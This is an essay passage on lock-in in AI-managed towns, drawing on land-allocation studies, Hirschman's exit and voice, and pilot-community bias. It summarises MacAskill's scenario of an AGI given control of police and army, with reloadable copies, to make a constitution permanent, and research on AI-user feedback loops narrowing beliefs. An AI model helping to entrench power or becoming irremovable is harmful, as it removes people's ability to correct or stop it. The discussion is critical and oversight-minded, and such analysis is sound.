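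Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, compared farms in the lottery area with farms in neighbouring counties. For 50 to 80 years, a difference in original plot size came with an almost equal difference in average farm size. The effect disappeared only after 150 years. In 1880, farms of the wrong size still reduced land values by roughly 20 percent. Farmers could buy and sell land throughout this period, but in a grid with no gaps, one farm can grow only if a neighbour gives up land.

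The effects of a checkerboard formula for allocating land have also faded only partly in another part of the American frontier. *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* estimates that past concentration of ownership still reduces land values by 4.5 percent.

In Tokyo, a layout inherited from before 1868 changed from a handicap into an advantage. Local lords had been required to keep estates in the city, which took up 19 percent of its land, until a new government forced them to release the estates to private buyers. Yamasaki, Nakajima and Teshima (2020), in *From Samurai to Skyscrapers*, found that the sites still had larger plots in 2011. Before the Second World War, land on the old estates was worth less than similar land elsewhere, apparently because the plots were too big for the buildings of the time. By 1983 it was worth more, because skyscrapers need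 large sites. Whether the layout looks like a mistake therefore depends on when it is judged.

Yamasaki and colleagues found this persistence only in the centre of the city, where developers had most to gain from combining small plots. They suggest that the prospect of a large profit encourages each owner to hold out for a higher price. If so, a planned town might become harder to redesign as it grew more successful.

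A change in the law can sometimes undo such lock-in. The American government once divided land in Palm Springs, California, in alternating blocks between the Agua Caliente tribe and a non-Indian landowner. Hardly anyone built on the tribe's land because of restrictions on selling, mortgaging and leasing it. After the government relaxed the restrictions in 1959, the number and value of homes there caught up with those on the neighbouring blocks, according to a study summarised in Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase*.

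Japan has gone further and redrawn whole districts. Martin's *How to redraw a city* describes land readjustment, in which owners pool their plots, planners lay out new streets and parks, and each owner gets back a smaller but usually more valuable plot or a share in a new building. A scheme normally goes ahead if two-thirds of the landowners agree. About 30 percent of Japan's urban land has been through some version of this. Nagoya's scheme took more than 40 years, and a vote among owners leaves out tenants, who may have more to lose. But land readjustment shows that a layout is less permanent if residents have a fair procedure for changing it.

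### Institutions that enforce themselves

Unlike a street, which stays in place even if everyone ignores it, an institution lasts only while people keep enforcing it. Founders die, and their successors reinterpret the rules or lose interest in them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, could remove these limits on how long institutions last.

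MacAskill imagines a dominant world power that wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it, then gives the AGI control of the police and the army. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. If later versions begin to drift, the power reloads the original to check them. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

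A government would not need all these powers at the start. If it could secure its position for ten years, it might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On a smaller scale, a contractor could use a five-year contract to become the only firm that understands a town's systems, which would make it hard for the town to refuse a renewal.

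The argument depends on developers being able to give an AGI a goal that stays fixed, which nobody can yet do reliably. If they failed, a town might be left with an enforcer that was just as hard to remove but had the wrong goal. When people point out that hardly anything in history has lasted, MacAskill usually replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable until the ball settles. That answers the claim that lock-in is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect lock-in soon. He expects it soon because of his forecasts about AGI, and a reader who doubts those forecasts can accept the mechanism and still expect lock-in to come much later.

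Permanent rules can also protect people. Residents are safer if no later government can repeal their right to leave, and MacAskill expects some treaties enforced by AGI to benefit both sides. It would be reasonable to make the rules about leaving very hard to change and those about daily life easy to change.

### Lost skills and shared beliefs

A better service is often worth the loss of a skill. Few people with a kitchen tap want to relearn how to carry water from a well. The loss becomes a form of lock-in when residents want to go back but no longer know how. Toyota could bring craftsmen back to its automated lines because some were still available. After thirty years of AI management, a town might find that nobody remembered how to run its clinics. Under a build-operate-transfer contract like the one announced for Aion Sentia, the authority that eventually took over the system would face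 the same problem unless it had trained its own staff.

Values and beliefs can also become fixed without anyone intending it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen because language models learn from people who have been learning from the models. Suppose a few residents tell their assistant that a new school is bad. The assistant passes this on, other residents repeat it, and the assistant treats each repetition as new evidence.

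Their mathematical model has one AI and n users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps making honest but imprecise observations. The AI gives weight a to what each user believes, and each user gives weight b to what the AI reports, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own evidence. A belief that travels from the AI to all the users and back returns with its weight multiplied by n × a × b. If

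n × a × b > 1,

old opinions gain weight faster than new observations can correct them, and the group is certain to settle on a false answer. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. With both at 0.05 it is 0.25, and everyone eventually reaches the truth.

The condition may be harder to meet in a large town than it looks, because people probably give less weight to each voice as the number of voices grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Residents who discussed their experiences with each other would also do better than the users in their model, who never talk to one another and never realise that the AI has been learning from them.

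The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and gave them opinions from an internet forum on four contentious topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert, but its only information was their own opinions. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the range. The researchers had told them how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

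Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real people is mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older GPT models over about a year. The trend in variety turned downwards each time the site switched to a newer version of a model, which is what the hypothesis predicts if newer versions have learned from more recent users. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

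They say they do not know why the drops occurred. People may also have changed what they used the chatbot for without changing their beliefs. A company that runs a town's assistant could test the idea properly by giving some neighbourhoods a version that does not learn from residents and comparing how far opinions spread in each group.

### Leaving and complaining

People who dislike a design can leave or try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and saw that exit can weaken voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts his attempt to explain why Nigeria's railways competed so badly with lorries. The businesses most likely to complain had switched to lorries, so nobody was left to press the railways to improve. Managers did not much mind losing the revenue because the state owned and subsidised the railways.

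If a designed town's AI booked clinic appointments badly, the richest tenth of residents might go to a private doctor. The operator would still get its fee from the council, and the people with the most time and influence would lose interest in the problem. The remaining residents may therefore be worse off when a few people can leave than when nobody can. Brasília's builders won their concessions by staying and organising.

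Residents are best protected if they can both leave and complain, and if the operator loses money when they go. Being able to complain is not enough, because organising is slow and sometimes dangerous. The families whom Chile's government moved out of Santiago's slums could neither refuse the move nor vote. A threat to leave also strengthens a complaint, at least where the operator needs the person who makes it.

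Several things could make leaving a designed town expensive:

- A household may own a home that it can sell only at a loss, or hold a tenancy that it would forfeit, as the Ahmedabad tenants would have done.
- One member of a family may want to go while the others want to stay, or a grandmother may need care from people who live nearby.
- Medical, school and work records may be in a form that no other town can read.
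- A personal assistant may have spent ten years learning how a household lives, and stop working at the town boundary.

An assistant becomes harder to give up with every year of use, so a family could find it easy to leave after one year and very hard after ten. Offering a free choice only at the beginning would not account for this. Deleting the app without leaving the town may not help much either, since the app's operator would still run the buses.

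Some residents cannot choose to leave. Someone with dementia depends on a relative's judgement, and a person in debt to the operator may not be free to go. Children are the largest such group. Their parents choose the town and can recover most of what they had by leaving it, but a child who spends ten years in an experimental school has used up nearly all of their schooling, so the trial was never reversible for them.

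Whether a society can change its values also depends on its children. MacAskill notes that values have shifted over time partly because each generation differs from its parents. He expects people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their own children. Every generation might then approve of the design it was born into, and a ruler would not need to watch or threaten anyone. Nothing so extreme is possible today, but having a town's AI teach every child the same lessons would be a step in that direction. Keeping several kinds of school would be an easy precaution.

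### What pilot communities can show

People who volunteer for a pilot community are usually those whom it suits, so its results can mislead, even though it seems to be the kind of reversible trial that Arrow and Fisher's argument supports. Suppose a design is worth 10 to a fifth of the population and −10 to everyone else. Most people can guess which group they belong to, so 90 of the first 100 volunteers will like it. The pilot's average result is 8, but the average would be −6 if the government imposed the design on the whole country.

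Departures make the pilot look even better. If the ten unhappy volunteers leave in the first year and researchers survey only those who remain, every answer will be favourable. The researchers need to follow the people who left, as the Ahmedabad study did. A pilot may also succeed because its staff are unusually keen, or because its members can rely on the hospital and jobs in the ordinary town next door.

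Nyerere made a mistake of this kind in Tanzania when he held up a Ruvuma village as a model. Its members believed in it, so its success was poor evidence of what would happen when police moved millions of people who did not believe in it.

A lottery among volunteers can show whether the design helped the kind of people who applied, but not how it would suit people who never did. That may be enough for a settlement that will only ever take volunteers, but not for a system that will run the buses and clinics of an existing city, where most residents never volunteered.

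### How AI could make leaving easier

AI could also reduce many of these difficulties. It could convert medical and school records to the next town's format, find a family a new job and flat before they give up the old ones, and explain local rules to newcomers in their own language. If automation made building much cheaper, a group that disliked one town could afford to start another. A household that could take its AI assistant along would lose less of its routine by moving than households do now.

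Existing ways of life also trap people, even though nobody planned them. A young woman in a village may be unable to leave because she has no money of her own and her family would never speak to her again. The car-dependent suburbs Boeing describes restrict people's routines as much as many planned settlements do. Rejecting an AI design leaves these arrangements in place, and they may be harder to leave than the design would have been. Comparing them fairly would require knowing how easily the same people could leave each one.

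These benefits depend largely on rules that the operator has little reason to want. A company that has spent years learning about a household would rather not hand the results to a competitor. The law could require it to transfer the household's records, but those would have to include what the assistant had worked out as well as what the family had typed in. Even then, the new assistant might not be able to use the old one's notes. Cheaper construction would help people less than it seems if land remained scarce, as it was in Ahmedabad and Santiago, and a grandmother who moved would still leave her friends behind.

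### Four questions before a town begins

Before adopting a system, a council can ask who could stop it, how quickly, what would be lost by stopping it, and whether people could then return to their old way of life.

Someone who does not profit from the AI system should have the power to stop it, and residents should be able to force a decision, for instance by petition. Residents may not notice when they need to do this, especially if the system has changed what they expect. The council could therefore require the system to stop after five years unless residents vote to renew it. They would be better informed when they voted if they had seen how a similar town managed without the system.

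People need to be able to stop the system faster than its mistakes spread. A booking system that sends urgent patients to the back of the queue does harm within hours, so clinic staff need to be able to override it themselves. Changes to a school can wait until the end of term, but some of the damage may be permanent by then, which is a reason to demand better evidence before the school opens.

The cost of stopping should include residents' expenses as well as the council's. The operator could deposit enough money at the start to cover moving expenses and a replacement service. Since the cost tends to rise with use, the council would need to re-estimate it every year and publish the result.

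Whether people could go back is the hardest of these to judge on paper. According to the OECD's chapter, a forest that regrows on cleared land can look much like the old one but have different ecological features. Similarly, a town could reopen its market hall and find that the traders had retired and their customers had lost the habit of coming. The best test is to practise going back for one week each year. Drivers and clerks could run the buses from a timetable they drew up themselves, and the clinic could take bookings by telephone. If the town could not get through the week, the council would know that it could no longer withdraw and should rebuild those skills while someone could still teach them.
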